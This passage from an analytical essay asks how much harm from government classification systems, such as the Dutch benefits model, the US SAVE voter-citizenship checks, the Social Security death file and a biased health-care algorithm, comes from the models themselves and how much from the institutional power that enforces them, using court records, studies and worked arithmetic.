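Not all of those cases resulted from the model. The compensation scheme covers benefits going back to 2005, eight years before the office introduced the model, and one ground for compensation is the harshness of the repayment rules. The office also selected families in other ways. In 2014 it stopped payments to more than 200 families because it suspected their childminding agency in Eindhoven. In another investigation, a tip about roughly 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to search for all of the approximately 6,000 applicants with that nationality. Officials made these discriminatory decisions without using the model's risk scores.

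The model affected who faced a review. Suppose two families, one Dutch and one foreign, each receive €9,000 and have a 30 percent chance of being unable to find a €200 receipt. Under the model, the Dutch family has a 2 percent chance of a review and the foreign family has a 6 percent chance.

| Family | Chance of review | Expected loss, all-or-nothing rule | Expected loss, proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
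| Dutch | 2% | €54 | €1.08 |
| Foreign | 6% | €162 | €3.24 |

A family's expected loss is the chance of review times the chance of a missing receipt times the repayment. In this example, the model makes the foreign family's expected loss three times as large as the Dutch family's, and the repayment rule makes both losses fifty times as large as necessary. Removing nationality from the model would have made the treatment fairer, but some families would still have been ruined. A proportionate repayment rule would have prevented most of the financial damage, though the discrimination would have remained.

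The two causes are hard to separate in real cases. There seems to be no published count of how many recognised victims the model had selected, so nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. Some of the later harms are also hard to attribute. More than a thousand children of affected families were placed in care, and many Dutch people blame the scandal. Statistics Netherlands found that child protection measures were more common among these families, but when it compared them with similar families, it found no clear evidence that the debts had increased the risk. Because the comparison used averages, it can't rule out that debt led to a placement in particular families.

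### How SAVE checks citizenship

The American government checks citizenship with a system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which compares a person's details with entries in government databases and returns either a status or a request for more information. It does not use machine learning. Congress ordered the system created in 1986 so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits.

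Election officials could also use SAVE before 2025 but rarely did. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) explains that officials had to pay for each query, submit voters one at a time and supply an immigration number, which election offices seldom have. SAVE also had no general access to records of people born in the United States.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to help states verify voters' citizenship. Two months later the department linked SAVE to the Social Security Administration's master file, which holds the details of everyone with a Social Security number. States could then search by that number and upload their entire voter rolls. This is data linking, which means joining records that agencies collected for different purposes, so that officials use a category from one set of records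 in the other.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, described how a SAVE check works. A state uploads a spreadsheet of names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE sends these to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether they match a record and whether that record lists the person as dead. The agency also returns a citizenship code: A for a citizen, B for a legal alien who may work, C for a legal alien who may not work, D for "Other", and E for a student with restricted permission to work. Some records have no code.

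The codes reflect why the agency collected them, which was to find out whether a person could work and earn benefits. For that purpose, it did not matter that a record might be some years out of date.

According to the government's request to the Supreme Court, *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026), SAVE searches another 16 government systems if the record does not confirm citizenship and an immigration number is available. An analyst then reviews any case that is still unresolved. If there is no immigration number, the automated search ends and SAVE prompts the state to supply one. The state usually can't, so it has to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

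Naturalised citizens are the most likely to have trouble with this process. A woman might get a Social Security number when she arrives as a foreign worker, and the Social Security Administration would correctly give her code B. Ten years later she becomes a citizen and registers to vote. As Sooknanan notes, she has no duty to tell the agency about the change until she requests a replacement card or claims a benefit. If she does neither, her code remains B.

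DHS knew about this problem. In internal reviews from July and September 2025, which Sooknanan quotes, officials wrote that gaps in the Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results" and that the modified system did not comply with the Privacy Act. The department had launched the system in May without first giving the public the notice and chance to comment that the Act requires for such changes.

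The voter may find it hard to correct the record permanently. If she shows her naturalisation certificate to a county clerk, the clerk can keep her on the roll, but this does not update her Social Security record. Another agency that checks her later could get the same result and ask for the same certificate.

### What 28,635 flags mean

The government told the Supreme Court that the new version of SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,270, as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

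A flag does not prove that someone is a noncitizen. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank where Friedman and Orey work, published an evaluation of SAVE on December 7, 2026. It found that 22 percent of flagged people were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026). Nissenbaum (2026) writes in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters. This must mean one in five flagged voters, because a fifth of 65 million would be 13 million people, about 450 times the total number of flags.

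If the 22 percent figure held everywhere, about 6,300 of the 28,635 people SAVE flagged would be citizens. SAVE would have wrongly flagged only about one in every 10,000 voters it checked, but those errors would make up more than a fifth of its flags. Very few registered voters are noncitizens, so even a tiny error rate among tens of millions of citizens adds up to a large share of the flags.

The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the government had lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99 to 97 percent, and that its measured accuracy had fallen from 99 to 98 percent in a year. These figures measure how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, not what share of flagged voters were citizens.

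The 22 percent figure may not apply to all 28,635 flags nationwide either. Nissenbaum reports that the researchers had detailed data from only four jurisdictions, and results vary widely from place to place. In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 voters, and The Texas Tribune reported that more than half were citizens. The Washington Times reported in June that a quarter of those flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship.

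| Share of flagged voters who are citizens | Citizens among 28,635 flags | Remaining flags |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (four jurisdictions) | 6,300 | 22,300 |
| 25% (Travis County, already proved) | 7,200 | 21,500 |
| 50% (Boone County, more than half) | 14,300 | 14,300 |

None of these rows is a national estimate. The share of flagged people who are citizens probably depends on how many residents were naturalised recently, whether the state checked its own records first, and how hard officials tried to settle each case. Someone who never answers a letter may be a noncitizen or a citizen who has moved. Nissenbaum gives the one-in-five figure as a minimum.

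In April 2026, Utah audited more than 2 million voter records and found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens, according to Friedman and Orey. That is at most one in about 38,000. At the same rate, 65 million records would contain around 1,700 noncitizens, far fewer than the 22,300 flags that remain after removing 22 percent. Other states have larger immigrant populations, so Utah's rate can't simply be applied to them. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that every flag nobody has disproved marks a noncitizen.

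The number of people who have to act could also exceed 28,635. States may have to contact voters when a search is inconclusive, and it is unclear whether the government's total includes all of these cases.

Even so, the Bipartisan Policy Center considers SAVE useful as a first screen because it can narrow a search, though it performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship. This seems right. If checking each voter by hand took a clerk half an hour, checking 65 million would take 32.5 million hours, and checking 28,635 would take about 14,300. The time saved is worthwhile only if clerks do these checks before removing anyone.

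### How states treated flagged voters

Brianna Lennon, the clerk in Boone County, checked the flags against her office's registration papers. One flagged man's form bore the initials of an employee who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony, so the office could identify him as a citizen from evidence it already had.

Texas officials asked flagged voters to prove their citizenship. State law gives voters 30 days to respond. According to Sauer, the flagged voters included four naturalised members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation that was already challenging SAVE in court. Two sent proof and stayed registered. The other two sent none, and their registrations remained cancelled when the government went to the Supreme Court in September 2026. Officials could have spared the Travis County voters who had already proved their citizenship the letter if they had found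 that proof first.

In Georgia, the State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) announced that SAVE had identified 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" on the state's rolls. Groves (2026), in *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*, reported that most of them had only applied to register, and the state had put their applications on hold while it investigated their citizenship. Others had been registered, but the state moved them to the same "pending" status after SAVE flagged them. Only about 150 of the 2,549 (6 percent) had ever voted.

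The government told the Supreme Court about "potential noncitizens", but the Georgia board's public announcement dropped the word "potential". Readers of the announcement could not tell that some of the people counted might be citizens, or that many were applicants whom the state had not yet allowed to vote.

As Sauer points out, DHS's standard agreement requires a state to seek further verification when SAVE does not confirm a voter's citizenship, and to give notice and a hearing, or whatever other process the law provides, before it removes anyone. Every state is therefore supposed to use SAVE as a first screen. But a hearing does little for a voter who never opens the notice, and Sooknanan found that some eligible voters had lost their registrations this way.

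The federal government also pressed states to act on flags. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reported in July that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had told election officials to "scrub" their rolls and threatened to withhold aid from states that did not comply. Mullin's department claimed that 250,000 noncitizens were registered in four states, nearly nine times the number that SAVE had flagged in 26 states, but did not explain how it had verified the figure. According to Groves, the administration also warned states that they could face criminal charges if they knowingly let noncitizens vote. Such warnings give election officials more reason to fear leaving a noncitizen on the roll than removing a citizen.

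Flags and voter records also reached investigators. By mid-January 2026, the immigration agency that runs SAVE had said DHS had referred about 10,000 cases. Separately, federal agents pursued hundreds of leads about noncitizen voting in Minnesota. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) quotes an email in which the second-in-command at the US attorney's office there wrote that, after prosecutors subpoenaed records on about 130 people, only one person had been referred for prosecution. A single referral does not prove that the others were citizens or had never voted illegally, but it is poor evidence for the large numbers officials had announced.

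### The court fight over SAVE

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued to stop the new system. On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled for them and set aside the 2025 changes. She found that the changes violated the Privacy Act, limits on sharing Social Security records, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which bars agencies from acting arbitrarily. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 after a public outcry over proposals to combine federal records about individuals in one data centre. In her view, the government had built much the kind of database that Congress wanted to prevent, and had used citizenship data it knew to be unreliable.

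Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio regained access to part of the new system after the ruling. They had settled an earlier lawsuit on terms that guaranteed them searches by Social Security number, and in July a federal judge in Florida ordered DHS to restore that access. For some weeks, those four states could use features that the rest of the country could not.

The government asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend Sooknanan's order while it appealed. Two of the three judges refused in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Cir., September 4, 2026). They held that the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act too late, and that they were not strong enough anyway.

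Solicitor General Sauer then argued before the Supreme Court that SAVE does not disqualify anybody. States had submitted 59.7 million voter queries by April 2026, yet the challengers had identified only four members whom a state had asked for proof of citizenship. "What produces the claimed injury is a State's decision to act", he wrote, and a SAVE response does not by itself change a voter's status. He added that the old system could confirm citizenship for even fewer citizens, so the update had made mistakes less likely.

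Sauer is right that Texas, not DHS, cancelled the registrations. But the four voters belonged to an organisation that had gone to court, so their number does not show how many people SAVE affected. In his argument about the old system, he also overlooks how seldom states used it. A system that cannot confirm most citizens does little harm if officials rarely use it, and a more accurate one can affect more people when states upload entire voter rolls. He also claimed that SAVE never reports that a person is not a citizen, but Sooknanan describes "Lawful Permanent Resident" as one possible response, which an election official would reasonably read as a finding that the voter is not a citizen.

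On September 25, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order and let the new system resume. The majority still rejected the argument that SAVE caused no injury. One League member in Louisiana had become a citizen, but her Social Security record did not show it, so the state would probably have asked her for more proof. The majority considered having to provide it enough of an injury for the organisations to sue.

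The majority nevertheless thought the government would probably win. It relied on a 1996 immigration law that bars government entities and officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The same law requires DHS to answer states that ask about a person's citizenship. The majority reasoned that officials could not obey both this law and a ban on sharing the records, and that Congress must therefore have meant the 1996 law to override the older privacy rules.

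Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by the Court's two other liberal justices. She argued that the 1996 law bars officials and agencies from restricting the exchange of information, but that when a statute forbids disclosure, the statute itself imposes the restriction. The majority called this distinction "illusory" because an official who cites the Privacy Act to withhold a record is still restricting the exchange. Jackson's reading fits the provision's wording more closely, while the majority's avoids giving officials contradictory duties.

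The justices also disagreed about harm. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, and the midterms were less than six weeks away. The majority said states could still use SAVE for individual inquiries in that period, and that blocking it made the elections harder to administer. According to NPR, Jackson criticised the majority for failing to consider the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

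In its temporary order, the Supreme Court predicted the outcome of the appeal but did not decide it. The order mainly concerns whether DHS may obtain the Social Security data. A citizenship code can be out of date even if the law allows one agency to send it to another, and the Court did not explain why data with known gaps are reliable enough for checking voters.

Stephen Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, argues that the system's return is unlikely to have a profound effect on elections and may slightly improve the voter rolls. Richer used to oversee voter registration in Maricopa County, Arizona. His view is plausible for national totals, since even 14,300 wrongly flagged citizens would be about 0.02 percent of the voters checked. But the low rate does not reduce the harm to a citizen whose registration a state cancels.

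The government has meanwhile tried to link voter records in other ways. NPR reports that it is using the revamped SAVE to compile lists of adult citizens in each state. The Justice Department also began collecting states' unredacted voter files to compare them with immigration databases. According to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*, a federal judge in Washington struck down that policy, saying the voting laws the department relied on were meant to protect the right to vote.

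## Whether the effects come from the model or from the power behind it

Solicitor General Sauer defended a government database before the Supreme Court by arguing that any injury to voters came from a state's decision to act. Critics of algorithmic systems often reason the same way, but they conclude that if the harm comes from what an institution can do to people, correcting its data and code will not be enough to stop it.

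Ali Alkhatib makes this argument in *To Live in their Utopia* (2021), a paper that applies Scott's account of states to machine learning. A program that learns from records can use only what the records contain, so it works in a simplified world where everything is clear and calculable, which Alkhatib calls a utopia. This simplified world does little harm while people treat it as a rough guide, but it becomes harmful when an institution judges people by it and punishes those who do not fit. A system that ignores transgender identity, for example, in effect requires transgender people to give up an identity they cannot give up, while most other people pass through the system without noticing.

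Alkhatib then explains why such mistakes last. An institution with little power has to adjust when people complain about its senseless rules or walk away. If people cannot leave, the institution can ignore them, and its picture of the world drifts further from their lives. In his view, the results become absurd when people have no standing even to complain about a system that treats them badly, let alone fix or escape it. Preparing the training data carefully doesn't prevent this drift, because it happens once the system is in use.

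He asks designers to deal with power "alongside the ongoing conversations about biases in data and code", in a passage that VentureBeat quoted when the paper came out. Leaving, contesting and repairing are separate abilities, and people may have one without the others. A borrower can try a second lender but may never learn why the first one refused. A voter flagged by SAVE can send in proof of citizenship but has no other electoral roll to join.

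Even people who cannot leave have some freedom in how they respond. In *The slovenly wilderness*, Horning draws on Scott's point that formal schemes depend on informal workarounds, and expects people to develop similar ones around AI systems. He thinks the burden will fall mainly on those whom the data misrepresent most.

Alkhatib's argument is a good explanation of why errors persist, but it is conceptual and can't be used to tell how much of a given harm comes from the institution's power and how much from its model.

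### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure an institution's hold over people. They had digital platforms in mind, because competition authorities struggle to define the market for a service such as video recommendations. They ask how much people's data would change if the company changed its algorithm. The answer is its performative power, *P*:

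*P* = the largest value, over all *f* in *F*, of (1/*N*) × the sum over all *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))].

The symbols mean the following:

- *F* is the set of algorithms the company could adopt, and *f* is any one of them;
- *N* is the number of people, and *u* is one person;
- *z*(*u*) is that person's data now, such as how long they watch a type of video;
- *z*(*u*, *f*) is what the data would be if the company switched to *f*;
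- dist is a measure of how far apart the two versions are, which the investigator chooses;
- E is the average over chance variation.

Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political videos a day. Under one new ranking, they would watch 25, 20 and 15 minutes. Ignoring direction, the changes are 15, 0 and 15 minutes, an average of 10, even though total viewing stays the same. Under another ranking, each person would watch 6 minutes more, an average change of 6. If the company could choose only these two rankings, *P* would be 10, the larger of the two averages. An investigator who tests a single change learns that *P* is at least as large as the effect of that change.

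Hardt and colleagues then work out what limits this power in a simple model where people alter their own records to get a favourable decision. Let γ be the value of a favourable decision and β the value of the best alternative elsewhere. A person will spend at most the difference, Δ = γ − β, on satisfying the algorithm, or nothing if the alternative is at least as good. It follows that

*P* ≤ 2 × *L* × Δ,

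where *L* converts the cost of changing a record into the distance between the old record and the new one. The 2 is there because people may already have spent up to Δ adapting to the present algorithm and could spend as much adapting in another direction to the next.

If a borrower values a loan from one app at $1,000 and could get $800 of that value elsewhere, the borrower will spend up to $200 to satisfy the app. With *L* equal to 1, *P* is then at most 400. Without an alternative, the borrower would spend up to $1,000, and the limit on *P* would rise to 2,000. Competition can remove this power. In a version with two firms offering interchangeable services, each lowers its bar until going any lower would lose it money, and *P* falls to zero.

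The formula can stay the same when a state replaces the platform, but the quantities change. A claimant cannot get childcare benefit from a rival tax authority, so β is close to zero unless emigrating is realistic. No second government competes by setting a lower bar. A state can also raise γ, the stake in the decision, by adding penalties such as a fine or the loss of a home. These differences all raise the limit.

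The measure can miss power over people who cannot change the inputs an algorithm uses. A tenant in Denmark cannot change her parents' birthplaces, even to keep her flat. An investigator who measured only the inputs to the decision would find no change in her data and wrongly conclude that the state had no power over her. To avoid this, *z* has to include outcomes such as her address or income. The measure also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a vaccination reminder that thousands of people follow would count as power too.

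A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), distinguishes two ways for an institution to make accurate predictions. It can learn from people as they are, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If a site shows you a video prominently because it predicts you will like it, the prediction becomes more likely to come true. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that the gain from steering is at most a fixed multiple of *P*, so an institution with little performative power can do hardly any better by steering than by learning alone.

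Steering can also hide a model's errors. The survey calls a model performatively stable if the data collected after its introduction give no reason to replace it. In the imaginary town, 240 of the 400 flagged households were overpaid. If 40 of the other 160 miss the deadline for sending proof, and clerks record them as "overpaid" too, the files will show 280 correct flags, and the model's apparent success rate will rise from 60 to 70 percent. When the analysts retrain the model on those files, they will find evidence that it was right about the 40 households it had misjudged. This supports Alkhatib's point about drift, and the cause here is the rule about missed deadlines.

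### Separating the factors

The number of people who wrongly lose something can be written as a product:

wrongful losses = people screened × share flagged × share of flags that are wrong × share of those acted on unchecked × share of those never corrected.

The model mainly determines what share of people are flagged and what share of those flags are wrong. Whether anyone checks a flag before acting on it, and whether the flagged person can get a mistake corrected, depends mainly on the institution's power and how that power is used. The next table compares the imaginary town with a neighbour that has a better model and more careful procedures.

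| Factor | Imaginary town | Neighbouring town | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households screened | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Share flagged | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Share of those acted on unchecked | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Share of those never corrected | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Wrongful losses | 60 | 3 | 20 |

The imaginary town has twenty times as many wrongful losses. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, so we can roughly divide the difference between them. The better model accounts for log 2 / log 20, or 23 percent, and the checks and corrections account for the other 77 percent. Both towns are invented, and if they had similar procedures and very different models, the models would account for most of the difference. Halving any factor halves the losses, so the arithmetic gives power no more weight than the model.

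But the last two factors may be easier to change in practice. Officials can decide tomorrow that nobody loses a payment until an inspector has looked at the case, but they can't reduce a model's mistakes just by deciding to.

The model and the power behind it are also harder to separate than they appear in the formula. Officials set the threshold, which affects both the share flagged and the share of flags that are wrong. If they flag more households than their inspectors can visit, more flags will go unchecked. The formula includes the number of people but not how much each one loses, which in the Dutch case depended heavily on the all-or-nothing repayment rule. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what a wrong flag is, and it leaves out people who should have received help but never appeared on a list.

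*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares two American welfare systems that agencies built in broadly similar ways. An error in one could give someone extra help they did not need. The other punished people, and shutting it down took nine years of litigation, a state supreme court decision and a $20 million settlement. The study concludes that the decisive factor is who bears the consequences of false positives. It also suggests why agencies drift towards control: their budgets record the money they save by refusing claims, but nobody can count the crises that a benefit prevented. The comparison shows that systems built in similar ways can have very different results, but two systems cannot establish a general rule, and they may have differed in other ways.

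### Living people in the death file

In April 2025 the American government classified thousands of people as dead while knowing they were alive. The case helps test the claim about power because no model was involved and nobody believed the classification.

The Social Security Administration's list of deaths, the Death Master File, has more than 142 million records going back to 1899. Banks, lenders and other agencies use it to stop payments to dead people and prevent fraud in their names. On April 7, 2025, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, sent memos to the agency's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek. According to Blumenthal and Warren (2026), two Democratic senators who later investigated, she asked for help preventing suspected terrorists and convicted criminals without lawful status from using Social Security numbers. Dudek ordered staff to add the people on her department's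 list to the death records.

The agency's watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), put the number of people at 6,231. The official explanations for choosing them did not quite match. Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025) reports that a White House official said they were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. The agency told the inspector general that they were no longer lawfully present because their parole, a temporary permission to stay, had ended. The people selected had obtained their Social Security numbers legally.

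The entry cancelled those numbers in practice. Weissert and Hussein reported in *Social Security is classifying more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead* (2025) that officials wanted to cut people off from work, benefits and financial services so that they would leave the country. Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior executive at the agency, later said in a sworn declaration that when the agency marks a living person as dead, banks immediately freeze the person's account and credit cards, and benefits stop. According to Latin Times' *6,300 Latino Immigrants Listed as ‘Dead’ by Trump Administration* (2025), about 1,000 people on the list had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, 41 had unemployment insurance and 22 had student loans.

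In the formula, the share of wrong entries was 100 percent. The share acted on unchecked was probably high too, since the file contained nothing to distinguish these people from the dead and so gave banks no reason to doubt the entries. Power alone does not fully explain the effect. Banks obey the file because nearly all of its millions of entries are true. If the government had kept a careless list of deaths, banks would have learned to check before freezing anyone's account.

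People could get the entry corrected, but only at some risk. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025) records that by April 18 nearly three dozen people had gone to field offices, proved they were alive and recovered their status. That was fewer than 1 in 170 of those on the list, though they had had less than two weeks to act. Schofield alleges that Jon Koval, a member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), described two welcome outcomes. Either the hardship would drive people out of the country, or they would visit a Social Security office, whose staff would send them to immigration officials for detention. If this account is accurate, the appeal process was part of the enforcement. Alkhatib's condition that people cannot contest a classification would then be met,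 even though these people had a formal right to contest it.

Koval's alleged remarks concerned a second list, naming 2.7 million people, which the Department of Homeland Security sent later that April. Schofield refused to help carry out the plan. He took a sample from the list and found that everyone in the sample was alive, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Trump Planned to Add 2.7M Living People to Social Security Death File* (2026). Some were American citizens, and one was a widow with permanent residence who was receiving survivor benefits. As far as Schofield knew, the Social Security Administration had not marked these people as dead when he retired in October 2025.

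The agency's current commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress that the agency had added no living people to the file since he arrived, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026). He took over in May 2025, so his statement does not cover the entries made in April.

The government partly reversed course that summer. In early June the agency stopped listing the 6,231 as dead. From June 23 it attached a new indicator to their numbers, meaning that the holder may have obtained the number properly but has no current immigration status. A New York Times report, excerpted in *Widespread Resurrections Reported But They’re Now Economic Zombies Instead* (2025), said that financial institutions checking these numbers would now see "unverified", which usually points to fraud or a mistake. It also described strong objections inside the agency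 on legal and data-quality grounds. One senior executive who objected had lost his job, but the agency eventually abandoned the false entry.

The new indicator may well be true of most people on the list, but an unnamed official said it would achieve the same goal, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security ‘Resurrects’ Immigrants From Death List; Benefits Still Blocked*. In *Sánchez, colleagues to Trump administration* (Office of Rep. Linda T. Sánchez, 2025), ten members of Congress objected that it could still keep people from working, opening a bank account or receiving benefits. The government had replaced a false category with a roughly accurate one and expected much the same result, because banks and agencies would still refuse the number.

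This is strong evidence that a classification can have consequences without being accurate or even sincere. It is weaker evidence of how extensive those consequences were, because no published figures show how many of the 6,231 people lost a job or an account, or whether fewer did after June. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* argues that many would probably stay and work off the books instead of leaving, which would defeat the stated aim despite the government's power over their records.

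The case also shows a weakness of performative power as a measure. An investigator has to decide whose data to include before calculating *P*, and the effect on a small group that officials have singled out will barely show in a national average. The change to 6,231 records is very large when averaged over the people on the list, but close to nothing when averaged over the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

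The inspector general decided against auditing the April entries but examined how staff correct the records of living beneficiaries mistakenly listed as dead. SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration’s Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026) reports that employees did not always record why they had removed a death entry. Without a recorded reason, a later reviewer may find it harder to tell how the mistake arose.

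### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin schools

If power produces the effects, an accurate prediction with little power behind it should change little. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is close to such a case. The state's education department uses data such as attendance, test scores and disciplinary records to estimate whether pupils in the middle grades will graduate on time. Schools see each pupil's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk, and the state lets them decide how to respond.

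In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated almost ten years of data and found that the system sorted pupils accurately by risk of dropping out. To see whether the labels helped, they compared pupils whose scores were just above or just below the boundary between two labels. Such pupils are nearly alike, so if those with the higher-risk label graduate more often, the label and whatever the school did in response are the likely cause. The estimates suggested that a higher-risk label might have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

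*False Alarm*, a 2023 investigation by The Markup, reported that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. This can be true alongside the finding on accuracy because about nine in ten pupils in Wisconsin graduate. In a group of 1,000 pupils, for example, about 100 will not. If the system flags 200 pupils and 50 of them fail to graduate, three quarters of its alarms are false. But the flagged pupils have a 25 percent chance of not graduating, compared with about 6 percent for the other 800. The system therefore ranks pupils well but is a poor basis for telling any one of them that they will not graduate.

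The Markup also found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils. This difference could have done serious damage if the state had used the labels to hold pupils back or exclude them from courses. The state did not, so any harm would have had to come through teachers' expectations. The graduation study could not separate the effect of those expectations from the effect of any extra help.

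Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. Dropping out is concentrated in certain schools and districts. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' surroundings, even if individual predictions were very accurate and effective help existed. In a later theoretical paper, *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Perdomo set out when a better prediction is worth more than offering help to more people.

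The Wisconsin results fit the claim about power but do not prove it. The estimate is too uncertain to show that the effect was zero, and even an increase of two or three points would matter to the pupils concerned. Schools may also have acted on the scores but given help that did not work. An earlier experiment suggests that how schools respond to warnings makes a difference. Faria and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools in the Midwest either to adopt an early warning system with a prescribed process for responding to its warnings or to carry on as before. After a year, 10 percent of students in the schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14 percent in the others, and 21 percent had failed a course, compared with 26 percent. The trial found no clear effect on suspensions or low grade averages.

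Helping someone takes a different kind of power from freezing a bank account. A school that wants to keep a pupil from dropping out needs tutors, time and the family's cooperation, and it can't order the pupil to succeed. An institution that can ruin someone with a false entry in its records may therefore be unable to help people whose problems it has correctly predicted.

### A health algorithm with a different label

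The best evidence against the claim comes from a case where the institution's power stayed the same and only the label changed. Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are limited, so the hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

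The study used records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Race was not a feature of the model, but Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

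The cause was the label the developers had trained the model to predict, which was the cost of each patient's care. They used cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but cost was a poor measure of need. At the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year, because unequal access and unequal treatment meant that they received less of it.

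Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same features and changed only what the models predicted. The table gives the share of Black patients among those scoring at or above the 97th percentile, the same cutoff as before.

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

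If a programme filled 3,000 places strictly by score, Black patients would get about 420 of them under the first label and about 800 under the last. The hospital's budget, threshold and authority over admissions would be the same in both cases, so none of the factors that represent power in the formula for wrongful losses would change.

In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also found that doctors deciding whom to enrol corrected a small part of the problem, much less than changing the label would have. This matters for any policy that relies on human review, because the doctors were reviewing a list that already left people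 out.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. These calculations from existing records reliably show which patients would have been selected under each label, but not how much healthier anyone would have become. In October 2019, soon after the study appeared, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

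Choosing the label was itself an exercise of power, as a defender of the claim could point out. The developers chose cost as the label, patients had no say, and most of them never knew that a score existed. This fits Alkhatib's description of people who cannot contest a system. But if every decision about a model counts as power, the claim becomes untestable, because no evidence could show that the model mattered. It is more useful to separate the authority to design a classification from its enforcement. In the example above, the choice of label moved hundreds of places even with enforcement held constant.

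### How far the claim holds

The health programme gave out a limited number of places, whereas the death file led to penalties. A hospital with 3,000 places will turn away everyone else whichever label it uses, so a better model can change who misses out but not how many. Penalties have no fixed number, so a government that stopped freezing accounts by mistake would not have to freeze other people's instead. It could prevent the mistaken freezes by changing its rules, without changing the records.

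The claim therefore holds best for penalties. Enforcement determines whether a category affects people's lives, and rules about checking and correction largely determine how many people are hurt and for how long. South African officials could not apply their racial definitions consistently, and the US government knew that the people it added to the death file were alive, but both classifications still bound the people they were applied to. The claim holds least well for scarce help, where the categories and labels largely determine who gets it.

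Even for penalties, the two causes are hard to rank, because each changes how much the other matters. The next table shows wrongful losses in the imaginary town with its present model and with an improved one, first under the town's own procedures and then under its neighbour's.

| Procedures | 40% of flags wrong | 20% of flags wrong | Households spared by the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks, few corrections | 60 | 30 | 30 |
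| More checks, more corrections | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The same improvement to the model spares ten times as many households in the town that rarely checks. Modelling errors matter most when an institution has great power and weak safeguards, which is a reason to examine such institutions' models closely even if power is the deeper cause.

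## Categories learned from data instead of set by officials

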